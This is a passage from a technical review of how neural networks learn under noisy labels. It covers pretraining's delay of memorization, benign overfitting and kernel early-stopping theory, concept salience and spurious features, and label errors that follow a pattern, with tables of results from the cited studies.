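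The theorem requires tight, well-separated clusters and a sufficiently wide network. The required width depends on the number of clusters but not on the number of examples. If ρ is at most δ/8, gradient descent from random weights reaches a network within O(K) steps that predicts the true class of every training input. This network also predicts the true class of new inputs that are equally close to a cluster centre.

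The noise limit Li and colleagues derive is fairly low. Two classes at −1 and 1 have a gap of 2, so the limit is 25% wrong labels. With ten evenly spaced classes, the gap is 2/9 and the limit is below 3%, compared with 90% for symmetric noise in the best case of Xue and colleagues' theorem. The limit is low partly because Li and colleagues place all the classes on a single line, where a few distant wrong labels can shift a cluster's average into a neighbouring class, and because it covers any choice of wrong labels within a cluster, including the most harmful one.

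A second theorem shows why memorization takes longer. If two inputs are a distance ε apart and their labels differ by δ, the weights must move a distance of at least roughly δ/ε to fit both. Wrong labels create many pairs of similar inputs with different labels, so fitting them requires a large movement. Learning the true classes requires much less movement, which grows only with the square root of the number of clusters.

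The proof relies on the network's Jacobian, the sensitivity matrix from the previous section. While the weights are close to their starting point, the network behaves roughly like a linear model with the Jacobian in place of F. For one setting, Li and colleagues proved that the true labels lie along the Jacobian's singular directions with large singular values, and the errors along those with small ones.

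They also computed the Jacobian of a 20-layer network for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, and the distribution of singular values was similar before and after training. So a network with random weights already has a few strong directions and many weak ones.

### What pretraining changes

Both theorems assume random starting weights, so they do not show what pretraining adds. To examine this, Xue and colleagues compared the Jacobians of two ResNet-32 networks at the start of training, one with random weights and one with contrastively pretrained weights. They computed the Jacobians on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, then trained both networks on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels flipped at random.

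The small singular values were much smaller in the pretrained network than in the randomly initialized one. By the formula above, this should delay memorization. Better alignment between the strong directions and the true labels could also have helped, but pretraining barely improved it. During training, the loss on mislabelled images fell much more slowly in the pretrained network than in the randomly initialized one, where it dropped sharply within the first few epochs. The pretrained network also reached very high test accuracy early in training.

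This explanation differs from the one for linear probes, which requires the true labels to lie along the strong directions of the representation. Here the two networks were about equally well aligned with the true labels, but the pretrained one fit everything else more slowly.

The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one type of network and one noise level. The initial Jacobian describes the network only at the start of training, because the Jacobian changes as the weights move. Xue and colleagues did not test whether shrinking the small singular values by some other means is enough to delay memorization. Pretraining changes many other properties of a network, so the smaller singular values may not be the only cause of the delay.

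### The warm-up stage

Delayed memorization helps methods such as DivideMix, which run a warm-up stage of ordinary training before looking for wrong labels.

Contrast to Divide, by Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, adds contrastive pretraining before the warm-up, so the network already has useful features when training on noisy labels begins. According to Xue and colleagues, this greatly improved DivideMix and ELR.

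But a few epochs of fine-tuning can still damage pretrained features if the noise is heavy enough. Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Robustness under Noisy Labels*, compared 5 epochs of full fine-tuning with 20 epochs of linear probing on CIFAR-100. They also tested their own method, TURN, which has two stages:

1. Train a linear probe, with a loss that gives less weight to labels the model considers unlikely.
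2. Use the losses to select examples that are probably labelled correctly, fine-tune the whole network on them for an epoch, and repeat.

The table gives test accuracy in percent under symmetric noise. The first two methods use ordinary cross-entropy.

| Pretrained model | 60% noise: fine-tuning / probe / TURN | 90% noise: fine-tuning / probe / TURN |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 88.5 / 81.2 / 90.6 | 62.3 / 64.2 / 84.4 |
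| ConvNeXt-T | 79.1 / 70.7 / 83.8 | 54.7 / 53.1 / 70.0 |
| CLIP-ViT-B | 80.2 / 74.2 / 84.1 | 26.8 / 52.2 / 72.6 |
| MAE-ViT-B | 60.2 / 48.3 / 64.3 | 7.6 / 20.3 / 28.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 66.1 / 67.2 / 73.3 | 0.8 / 49.2 / 59.6 |

At 60% noise, fine-tuning beat the probe for four of the five models. At 90%, the probe did better for four of the five, and the fine-tuned ResNet-50 was no better than guessing. Plots of the representations showed the classes mixed together after fine-tuning at 90% noise, especially for MAE-ViT-B, whose classes were poorly separated to begin with.

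Ahn and colleagues also tested TURN with parts removed, at 90% label noise. ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 45.5% without the linear stage, and to 45.9% without selecting examples. Training the linear classifier first helps because it can identify many of the wrong labels before fine-tuning changes the features. Training in this order is not enough by itself, because most of those labels must also be left out of fine-tuning.

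### Networks that did best after memorizing

The argument so far assumes that memorization is harmful when it happens. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, challenge this assumption. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 2,800 CIFAR-10 images of each, plus 1,400 images of automobiles (20% of the training set), each with a fixed random label of "cat" or "dog". A network can fit those random labels only by memorizing them. Throughout training, they measured test error on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs.

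As expected, shallow networks and networks with frozen random features eventually had higher test error as they fitted the automobiles. But the larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error after fitting every random label, and it hardly rose afterwards, so stopping early gave them no visible benefit.

The result also held with cross-entropy loss, randomly cropped and flipped images, and a learning rate that fell during training. Under these settings, five networks with about 2.7 million weights each stayed close to their best test error for the rest of the run, which lasted up to 2,000 epochs.

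Automobiles look unlike cats and dogs, so a network might memorize them without changing its predictions for the test images. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with random labels on 1,400 of the 7,000 cats and dogs. The larger deep networks again did best after fitting all the random labels, although some trained with squared loss then got visibly worse.

However, this version had little label noise. With two classes, half of the random labels are correct by chance, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong. In other runs, the share of random labels rose to 80%, but those labels were all on automobiles, while every cat and dog kept its true label. No experiment tested a network on classes in which 40% or 60% of the labels were wrong.

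Large networks do get worse at those noise rates. When Szczecina and colleagues trained an 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, its accuracy fell quickly after peaking. A standard network of that design has about 11 million weights, or more than 200 per training image, while the main experiments of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová went up to about 100. Size alone therefore does not make memorization harmless. The amount of noise and whether it affects the tested classes probably matter too.

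### Benign overfitting

Benign overfitting means fitting all the wrong training labels while still predicting new examples well. This is possible because a model can treat one training image differently from all others. If it learns "cat" for one mislabelled photograph of a dog but still classifies every other dog correctly, memorizing that error barely affects its accuracy on new images.

The earlier example with 1,000 labels did not cover this possibility because it measured predictions only on the training images. A model that fits all 1,000 directions gets 30% of those images wrong, but its error on new images can be much lower.

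Boncoraglio and Zdeborová looked for conditions under which a model predicts best at the end of training. This is a stronger requirement than benign overfitting, where a fully trained model predicts well but can still be slightly worse than it was earlier in training.

They found them for kernel methods, which predict a label for a new input from its similarity to each training input. In their model, a share ε of the labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. When inputs have many dimensions, the matrix of similarities between training inputs acts like the sum of two parts:

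K = μ₁²C + μ⋆²I

C contains the ordinary linear similarities, which the model uses to learn the rule. I is the identity matrix, which connects each training input only to itself, so it lets the model fit a single label without directly changing its predictions for new inputs.

The deciding quantity is the ratio μ₁/μ⋆, the strength of the linear part relative to the other. The best time to stop depends on how it compares with a critical value:

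c(ε) = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

| Share of random labels, ε | Critical ratio, c(ε) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.03 |
| 20% | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.16 |

If the ratio is above the critical value, test error falls and then rises, so early stopping helps. If the ratio is below it, test error falls throughout training, but another kernel would do better. At the critical value, the fully trained model fits every random label, and its test error is the lowest that any kernel in the family reaches at any stopping time. The amount of training data does not affect the critical value.

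The ridge formula explains this result. At the end of training, the linear part has fitted a share s/(s + b) along a direction where C has eigenvalue s, with b = (μ⋆/μ₁)², just as ridge regression with penalty b would. The kernel matches every training label, but on new inputs it predicts like a regularized model. When the ratio is too high, this built-in penalty is too weak for the noise, and early stopping partly compensates. When the ratio is too low, the penalty is too strong, so the model never fits the rule closely enough for further training to hurt.

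More noise calls for a stronger penalty, so the critical ratio falls as ε rises. A kernel with a ratio of 0.73 needs no early stopping when 20% of labels are random but benefits from it when more than 26% are. Even then, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová calculated gains of only a few tenths of a percentage point for this kernel.

### Does robustness depend on stopping in time?

None of the networks in these experiments were pretrained, and even the frozen features were random. The results therefore do not contradict the finding that pretraining delays memorization, but they make the delay's importance less certain. If some networks can memorize wrong labels without harm, a delay is not always necessary for robustness. A pretrained network might instead do well because it fits errors in a way that hardly affects its predictions on other images. Arpit and colleagues suggested in 2017 that greater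 capacity might have this effect in networks trained from scratch.

Earlier results do not show which explanation is right. Khanal and colleagues found that pretrained networks beat networks trained from scratch even when each was stopped at its best epoch. The pretrained networks could have done better because they had more time to learn the true pattern before memorization began, or because they had better features. Szczecina and colleagues found that pretrained networks' performance declined more slowly after its peak, which could mean that they memorized fewer errors or that each memorized error harmed performance less.

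Comparing the networks at equal levels of memorization would help separate these explanations. If a pretrained network and one trained from scratch had both fitted every wrong label, but the pretrained one had lost less accuracy from its peak, delayed memorization could not fully explain its robustness.

The kernel theory cannot predict the outcome for pretrained features because its critical ratio depends on the assumption that the true rule has no special relation to the directions along which the inputs vary most. Pretrained features often violate this assumption, as Wang and Zhang's test on ImageNet features showed. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that alignment between the true rule and these directions could change the point at which early stopping begins to help.

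## The correct concept as the easiest pattern to learn

Faulty labels often fit several general patterns at once, whereas the explanations so far treat wrong labels as scattered errors that a model can fit only one by one. If a weak model labels photographs of dogs and cats, its labels may mostly follow the animal but partly follow the background, because it saw more dogs outdoors during its own training. Pretrained models may also be robust because training settles on the pattern that the representation makes easiest to learn, and pretraining often makes the correct pattern the easiest.

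### Three ways to measure salience

If a concept is salient when it is easier to pick out than the other patterns that would fit the same labels, its salience depends on what those patterns are. A concept that is salient when the only alternative is hard to learn may not be salient in the same model when an easier pattern fits the labels almost as well.

The simplest measure, which Burns and colleagues suggested, is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on correct labels for the concept. It shows whether the information is present in a usable form. But linear probes may decode hundreds of concepts from a good representation almost perfectly, and then accuracy cannot rank them.

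A second measure is the number of correct labels a classifier needs to learn the concept. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. A classifier trains on a first block of labels and predicts the next block, which is then added to the training data, and the process repeats. Each label adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the classifier gave that label, so a label predicted at 0.5 adds 1 bit and one predicted at 0.99 adds about 0.01. The total, called the description length, is short when the classifier learns the concept quickly.

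The number of examples a model needs to identify a concept should be averaged over many samples. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports that when a language model inferred a concept from examples in its prompt, 72% to 96% of the variation in this number came from which examples were drawn, and the rest came from the concept itself.

Unlike the first two measures, the third compares the correct concept with a rival. It divides the rival's description length by that of the correct concept, so a ratio above 1 means the correct concept is easier to learn. Only this measure matches the definition of salience, but researchers need to know what the rival is to use it.

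### An easy concept that loses

Suppose dogs and cats are equally common in a set of photographs, and half of each are outdoors. A weak teacher always labels outdoor dogs and indoor cats correctly. It labels the other photographs by the animal 60% of the time and by the background 40% of the time. Its labels therefore match the animal in 80% of all photographs and the background in 70%.

The student represents each photograph with two numbers. The first is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and the second is +10 for outdoors and −10 for indoors. A linear probe decodes either concept with 100% accuracy.

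If we fit a ridge regression with penalty β to the teacher's labels, averaging the squared error over photographs, the animal contributes 0.6 × 1/(1 + β) to each prediction and the background contributes 0.4 × 100/(100 + β). When the two conflict, the larger contribution decides the prediction.

| Scale of animal / background | Penalty β | Contribution of animal / background | Accuracy on the animal |
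|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 10 | 1 | 0.30 / 0.40 | 50% |
| 1 / 10 | 0.1 | 0.55 / 0.40 | 100% |
| 10 / 10 | 1 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 100% |

In the first row, the student learns to classify backgrounds. It classifies animals no better than chance, with a PGR of −1.5, although 80% of its training labels were right and a probe with the same penalty would decode the animal perfectly. In the third row, the labels and the penalty are unchanged, but the animal is as prominent as the background, and the student corrects all of the teacher's errors.

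Safeguards that work against random errors can do harm here. Weakening the penalty corrects the student in the second row, but stopping early harms it, because the background's contribution remains larger until training time 1.1 under gradient descent with no penalty.

### What noisy training leaves in a network

In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much a network trained on noisy labels still encodes about the true ones. They trained networks from scratch, so the architecture, rather than pretraining, made some patterns easier to learn than others. They then fitted a linear model to the network's representations using a small set of correct labels, and called the linear model's test performance the representation's predictive power.

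In their most useful test, the wrong labels followed a pattern of their own. They put a pink pixel in each CIFAR-10 picture and used its position as the true label, while the wrong labels gave the class of the object in the picture. A multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in image structure, needed far fewer examples than a convolutional network to learn the pixel's position, though both eventually reached 100% accuracy with clean labels. Convolutional networks are also good at recognizing objects, so the pattern in the wrong labels was easy for them to learn.

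The table gives percent accuracy at finding the pixel. The first figure in each pair is for the network's own predictions after ordinary training, and the second is for the linear model applied to a network trained with DivideMix.

| Labels that give the object | Perceptron: predictions / linear model | Convolutional: predictions / linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5 / 100 | 68.1 / 100 |
| 75% | 60.2 / 100 | 27.0 / 15.0 |
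| 90% | 31.1 / 98.7 | 13.2 / 10.7 |
| 100% | 10.3 / 99.7 | 10.1 / 10.2 |

With the same labels, the perceptron kept the pixel's position, while the convolutional network lost it once the object labels were in a clear majority. This supports the idea that the outcome depends on how easily each network learns each pattern.

The last row also shows a limit of the measure. When every label gives the object, the labels contain no information about the pixel, so the perceptron cannot have learned the pixel's position from them. It must have preserved information that was already in the picture. Predictive power can therefore be high merely because training left a feature intact. Comparing with an untrained network helps to distinguish learned features from preserved ones. The paper's appendix makes this comparison for networks that process graphs. In the network best suited to one task, the linear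 model was almost exact before any training.

A network can also learn the wrong concept when it is as easy to learn as the correct one. Li and colleagues changed 80% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to the next class on the list. A network trained on these labels with DivideMix scored 0.2% because it had learned the shifted labels. But a linear model fitted on its representations with 50 correct labels per class scored 76.1%, close to the 77.1% for a network trained on clean labels. Predicting the next class takes the same features as predicting the correct class, so the representation makes neither rule easier to learn, and the network learns the rule that matches most of the labels.

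Li and colleagues proved a version of this for the case where the true and wrong labels both depend on the same intermediate features and the true label is a linear function of them. Under some simplifying assumptions about training, a network that can learn those features efficiently will still represent the true labels well after training on a mixture of true and wrong labels.

### Rival features in language models

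Pretrained language models often rely on crude cues even when their representations contain better ones. When BERT is fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another, it tends to predict that it does if the two share all their words. For example, it predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet a probe can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

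In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether relative ease explains this. They trained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A target feature, such as agreement between subject and verb, always determined the label. A spurious feature, such as a singular noun just before the verb, accompanied it in training. The only evidence against the spurious feature came from sentences that had it without the target feature. The team varied the share of these sentences from 0% to 50%.

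They built 20 such datasets, each starting from 2,000 sentences. For each one, they divided the description length of the spurious feature by that of the target, and recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which the model learned the target almost perfectly. The models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases, the ratio predicted the outcome better than the description length of either feature alone. When the target was the easier feature, T5 learned it even without counterexamples.

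BERT and T5 could learn every target feature when they trained on it alone, so their failures came from an easier feature keeping them from using a harder one, not from missing information. A small network trained from scratch on number sequences behaved similarly. When the target was "contains a 1", it ignored the spurious feature after seeing counterexamples in only 0.1% of its training data, but when the target was "the first number equals the last", it kept making errors even if counterexamples were common.

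These labels contained no errors, so the target always fitted them at least as well as the rival did, and the two fitted equally well when there were no counterexamples. The rival can fit a weak teacher's labels better than the target does. Lovering and colleagues also note that they did not show a causal link. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same ratio to reinforcement learning with GPT-2, using feature pairs with ratios from 0.19 to 5.64, and reported the same kind of bias.

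Pretraining changes which of two equally predictive features a model relies on. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks whose labels fitted two rules equally well. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different labels.

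Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical features when trained on them alone, but they still used the surface rule when both rules fit the training data. Only the version pretrained on 30 billion words used the grammatical rule with some regularity, and it needed few or no counterexamples to do so reliably. Most of the pretraining therefore served to make models more likely to use grammatical features they could already learn. A probe that only checks whether a feature is present would miss most of this change.

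### Features that a network learns but does not use

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same gap in image classifiers. Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 240 of its 4,795 training pictures break the pattern. The team fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on versions of the data with different shares of matching backgrounds, then tested each network on the full pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives each network's accuracy on the group of pictures where it did worst.

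| Training pictures with the matching background | Full pictures | Bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network trained only on matching backgrounds did very badly when bird and background conflicted, but it recognized the birds almost as well as the other networks did when the background was removed. It had learned both the bird and background features but gave the background more weight.

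If that is right, changing the last layer's weights should be enough to repair the network. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the representation and retrained only the last layer, on a small set in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on a task of recognizing blond hair, where gender was the competing feature, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on a task of detecting toxic comments.

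They also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder image below. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks ignored the harder image and scored 0% on pictures where the two conflicted. Logistic regression could still decode the lower image with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. A large enough difference in difficulty can therefore keep a network from learning the intended feature at all. When only 1% of the training pictures were counterexamples, logistic regression could decode cars and trucks too.

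In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains vulnerable to spurious correlations. The method also requires correct labels for cases where the two features conflict, and a weak teacher is likely to mislabel those cases.

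How easily a feature can be decoded after training is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reports that training methods meant to stop language models from using a biased cue made the cue easier to decode from the models' representations.

### Experiments that change salience directly

In the language results, models tended to use a feature more when it was easier to learn. Testing whether the ease itself causes this requires changing how easy the feature is to learn while keeping the labels the same.

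Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues did this with artificial data in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). Each input contained a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was no more reliable. They made the shortcut easier to learn by multiplying its scale, as in the dog and cat example. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks relied on the shortcut even if it was less reliable. In one series of experiments, where the shortcut had 64 times the scale and predicted the label 85% of the time, deeper networks relied on it more. Linear networks were relatively unbiased. This agrees with the dog and cat example, where the student would use the animal if it trained to the end without a penalty.

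The effect also appeared in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colours predicted the class. An 18-layer network relied too much on the circle's colour when the circle was larger, even if the square's colour was more reliable.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, proposed a way to measure ease in real networks. For a set of labels g, they define availability as

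A(K, g) = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

K is a matrix computed from the network's Jacobian. Each entry describes how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. Availability is high if the labels lie along the directions that the network learns fastest. In the dog and cat example, availability is 0.01 for the animal and 1.00 for the background.

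Lim and colleagues took handwritten digits from two classes, added a corner patch mostly to digits from one class, and varied the patch's width from 1 to 7 pixels. Larger patches made the shortcut label more available. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the shortcut labels for Waterbirds and for a hair-colour task were more available than the true labels, and the network's test predictions matched the shortcut labels more closely than the true ones.

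In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) changed the pretrained representation, which none of these experiments did. They pretrained 278 small language models, differing only in their random seeds, on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the coordinates. They then fine-tuned the models to compute angles between lines joining cities, using examples entirely within the Americas or entirely outside them. The test combined cities from both regions.

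Most models learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new examples of the same kind. On the mixed test, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models had nearly the same pretraining loss. Most had therefore fit the labels in a way that did not carry over between regions.

Yang and Park next added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal activations during both training stages, and accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 17% with shuffled coordinates, which still identified each city but put it in the wrong place. They also trained two poor models to copy the internal activations of a good one. After fine-tuning, the two models reached 28% and 27%, while copying the good model's outputs gave no improvement. Copying activations also helped Pythia, a family of ordinary language models. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model,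 accuracy on questions that combine two facts rose from 25.6% to 40.3%.

This is good evidence that the representation causes the difference, because the fine-tuning labels were the same throughout. But the labels were all correct, and Yang and Park did not identify the rival solution that the poorly performing models had learned. No experiment here changes how salient a concept is in a pretrained model and then trains the model on wrong labels that follow a known rival solution.

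### What salience adds to the geometric account

When label errors are purely random, salience adds little to the explanation. The only alternative to learning the true pattern is memorizing errors one at a time, which is slow and uses many weak directions. Calling the correct concept the easiest pattern therefore means much the same as saying that the true labels lie along the strong directions.

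The two accounts differ when the errors form a pattern of their own. The geometric account does not cover rival concepts, because its proofs assume that the errors are spread evenly over all directions. Strong directions help a model learn whichever concept lies along them, which in the dog and cat example was the background. Applying Lim and colleagues' measure to both the true labels and the rival ones extends the geometric account to this case.

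How easily a model learns a feature also depends on more than singular values. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues kept the scale of the features equal but passed the core feature through extra random nonlinear layers. This made the core feature harder to recover from the input, and the model relied more on the shortcut. A linear analysis of the input would not capture this kind of difficulty.

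How easily a model learns a pattern depends on more than its representation. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues show mathematically in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the scale of a network's initial weights, and how it differs between layers, affects whether fine-tuning reuses pretrained features and refines them. Two models could therefore learn different patterns from the same labels even if the same concepts were equally decodable in both.

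### The risk of circular reasoning

Salience can explain any result after the fact if we judge whether a concept was salient by whether the student outperformed its teacher. Used this way, it can't help us predict whether a student will outperform its teacher.

Lim and colleagues found their shortcut labels for real images by inspecting the network's predictions on the test set, so they already knew that the network had learned those labels when they measured availability. Their result is therefore weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would have been, although the measurement could still have shown that the labels had low availability.

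Li and colleagues define a network as a good fit for a pattern if it can learn the pattern from few examples. They found that networks that learn a pattern quickly from clean labels also retain it better under noise, but this does not explain why the pattern was easy to learn in the first place. They measured how many clean examples each network needed to learn the pink pixel, but for ordinary CIFAR images they assumed that convolutional networks fit the task better because of their design.

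The ratio that Lovering and colleagues used comes from separate training runs, so its predictions can be tested. However, those runs fine-tune all the weights of the same model on similar sentences. The ratio therefore predicts one fine-tuning result from another, and does little to show which property of the pretrained representation is responsible.

A stricter test would measure how easy the concept and a named rival are to learn before the student sees any noisy labels, then use the comparison to predict which students will succeed. Yang and Park did part of this test by applying a linear probe to each pretrained model before fine-tuning, but they did not measure a rival. The probe scores predicted generalization clearly better than chance. About a quarter of the models in the top tenth by probe score were among the 15 that later generalized best, compared with 5% of all models. However,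 that top tenth included only 7 of the 15.

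## When label errors follow a pattern

Averaging removes random errors, but it preserves a mistake that a labeller makes on every input of a certain kind.

### A consistent labeller

In the earlier example, 1,000 images formed ten tight clusters, and a random 30% of the labels were wrong. Suppose the labeller instead gets every image in three clusters wrong and every image in the other seven right. The share of wrong labels is still 30%. A model that fits the ten cluster directions gives each image the average label of its cluster, and in three clusters that average is the wrong label.

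When errors are random, only about 1% of the noise falls in the ten directions the model fits, whereas all of this labeller's noise does. The table shows how often each model misclassifies new images from the same clusters.

| Labels per cluster | Random errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 30% |
| 25 | 2% | 30% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 30% |

More data averages out random errors but not consistent ones. The theorem by Xue and colleagues doesn't protect against consistent errors, because its 50% limit has to hold inside every cluster, and consistent errors can exceed that limit in some clusters.

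### When a better representation does harm

Patterned errors can affect only part of a cluster. Suppose half of a set of photographs show dogs (+1) and half show cats (−1), 30% of each are blurred, and the labeller calls every blurred photograph a cat. Then 15% of the labels are wrong, all of them on blurred dogs. The table gives the scores from an ordinary least-squares fit to these labels, where a positive score means "dog".

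| Photograph | Representation of the animal only | Representation of the animal and the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Blurred dog | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sharp cat | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Blurred cat | −1.0 | −1.7 |

The model with the poorer representation cannot tell blurred dogs from sharp ones, so it corrects every error, while the model with the richer representation repeats them all. Penalizing large weights or stopping training early would help the second model only by limiting how much it fits the blur direction. If it fully fits the animal direction, it repeats the errors once it fits more than 57% of the blur direction.

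Even when the representation encodes the attribute, a linear model may not learn the errors. If the labeller instead swaps "dog" and "cat" on every blurred photograph, twice as many labels are wrong, but the same linear model scores every dog 0.4 and every cat −0.4, so it makes no mistakes. To copy this labeller, it would need a direction for the combination of animal and blur, such as a separate cluster for blurred dogs. The effect of label errors therefore depends on whether they lie along directions that the model fits, and the share of wrong labels is a poor guide to that.

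### The limits of guarantees for random noise

The strongest guarantees do not cover such labellers because they assume symmetric noise. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that when the rate of symmetric noise is below (K − 1)/K, a classifier whose predicted class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow eventually becomes as accurate as any classifier can be, without any correction for noise.

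A model trained on noisy labels converges to the probabilities with which the labeller assigns each class. This does no harm as long as the true class remains the most probable, but if the labeller calls every blurred dog a cat, the model learns to do the same.

For general noise, Priebe and colleagues only conjecture that methods that use the noisy data will beat methods that ignore it. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan say in *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise* that theorists had studied simple noise models extensively but errors that depend on the input much less.

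### Heavy noise with the true label in the lead

The best-known experiment on extreme label noise stays within these limits. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added up to 100 randomly labelled images for each one.

| Dataset and network | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
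| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer | 5 | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

Some of the random labels are right by chance. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 of every 101 labels for a digit are correct and about 10 go to each wrong digit. That lead of one percentage point was enough for the network to learn the digits, given sufficient data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed 2,000 correct labels (22,000 labels in total) when there were 10 random labels for each, and 10,000 (510,000 in total) when there were 50.

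Rolnick and colleagues explain the result by opposing gradients that cancel within each batch, the group of examples that the network processes before an update. In an infinitely large batch with α random labels per correct one and m classes, the loss for each image is proportional to

−log p(true class) − α × (1/m) Σₖ log p(class k)

The second term is lowest when all classes have equal probability, so it makes the network less confident without favouring any one wrong class. A small network trained directly on this loss did not lose accuracy as α rose. If a labeller always gave the same wrong answer for some kind of image, the second term for those images would instead be −α log p(wrong class), which favours that class and outweighs the first term whenever α is greater than 1.

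They also tested "structured noise". On MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made some wrong digits more common than others, until the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the right one. They favoured either the digits that networks most often confuse with the true one, the digits they least often confuse with it, or randomly chosen digits. In all three cases, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two labels were nearly tied. At the tie it fell to around 50%, as expected from guessing between the two.

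With this noise, the probability of each label depends only on the true digit, not on how it is written, so nothing in a picture of a 1 indicates whether its label will be wrong. In the main experiments, each image appeared many times, once with its correct label and otherwise with random ones. Using different images for the noisy labels gave almost the same accuracy, so the repetition was not responsible for the result. But in both versions the true label was the most common one for every kind of image, which would not hold if a labeller consistently mislabelled one kind.

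Wrong labels also do the most damage on images that resemble the test images. When the extra images came from CIFAR-100 and carried random CIFAR-10 labels, accuracy fell only about half as much as with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Adding pure static with random labels did not lower accuracy.

### Errors that depend on the image

To simulate human labelling mistakes more closely, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, trained 10 to 20 "rater" networks on about half of a correctly labelled dataset and had them label the other half. Each image then kept the label of one randomly chosen rater. Hard images are more likely to get wrong labels this way, as they are with human annotators. On CIFAR-10 images each labelled by about 50 people, the simulated errors were modestly closer to the human ones than random errors were.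 On a scale where 0 means identical label distributions, the distance at the lowest noise level was 0.180 for the simulation, 0.196 for asymmetric noise and 0.207 for symmetric noise.

Pretraining still helped when label errors followed a pattern. Gu and colleagues compared three network designs with and without ImageNet weights on CIFAR-10 and on classifying cats and dogs. The pretrained networks were more accurate, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the raters' error rate rose (from 11% to 33% on CIFAR-10). ImageNet weights did not help on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes, probably because these images look nothing like ImageNet photographs.

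This result is better for pretraining than the result on real human labels, where Szczecina and colleagues found that pretraining's advantage hardly grew with the number of errors. Two differences may explain the gap. ImageNet contains many classes of cats and dogs, so weights pretrained on it already carry information from correct labels about the distinction that the raters got wrong. The raters also differed in design and training, so they sometimes labeled the same kind of image differently, and some of their mistakes could cancel out.

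The next table compares the harm from simulated errors with the harm from the same number of random ones. It gives test accuracy in percent for a 50-layer network after ordinary training and does not separate pretrained networks from others.

| Task | Raters' error rate | Simulated errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11% / 19% / 48% | 83.6 / 78.4 / 60.1 | 78.7 / 72.9 / 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% / 38% / 43% | 58.8 / 51.1 / 46.7 | 42.3 / 34.4 / 29.9 |
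| PatchCamelyon | 10% / 18% / 23% | 82.1 / 78.9 / 75.7 | 82.6 / 82.2 / 81.6 |
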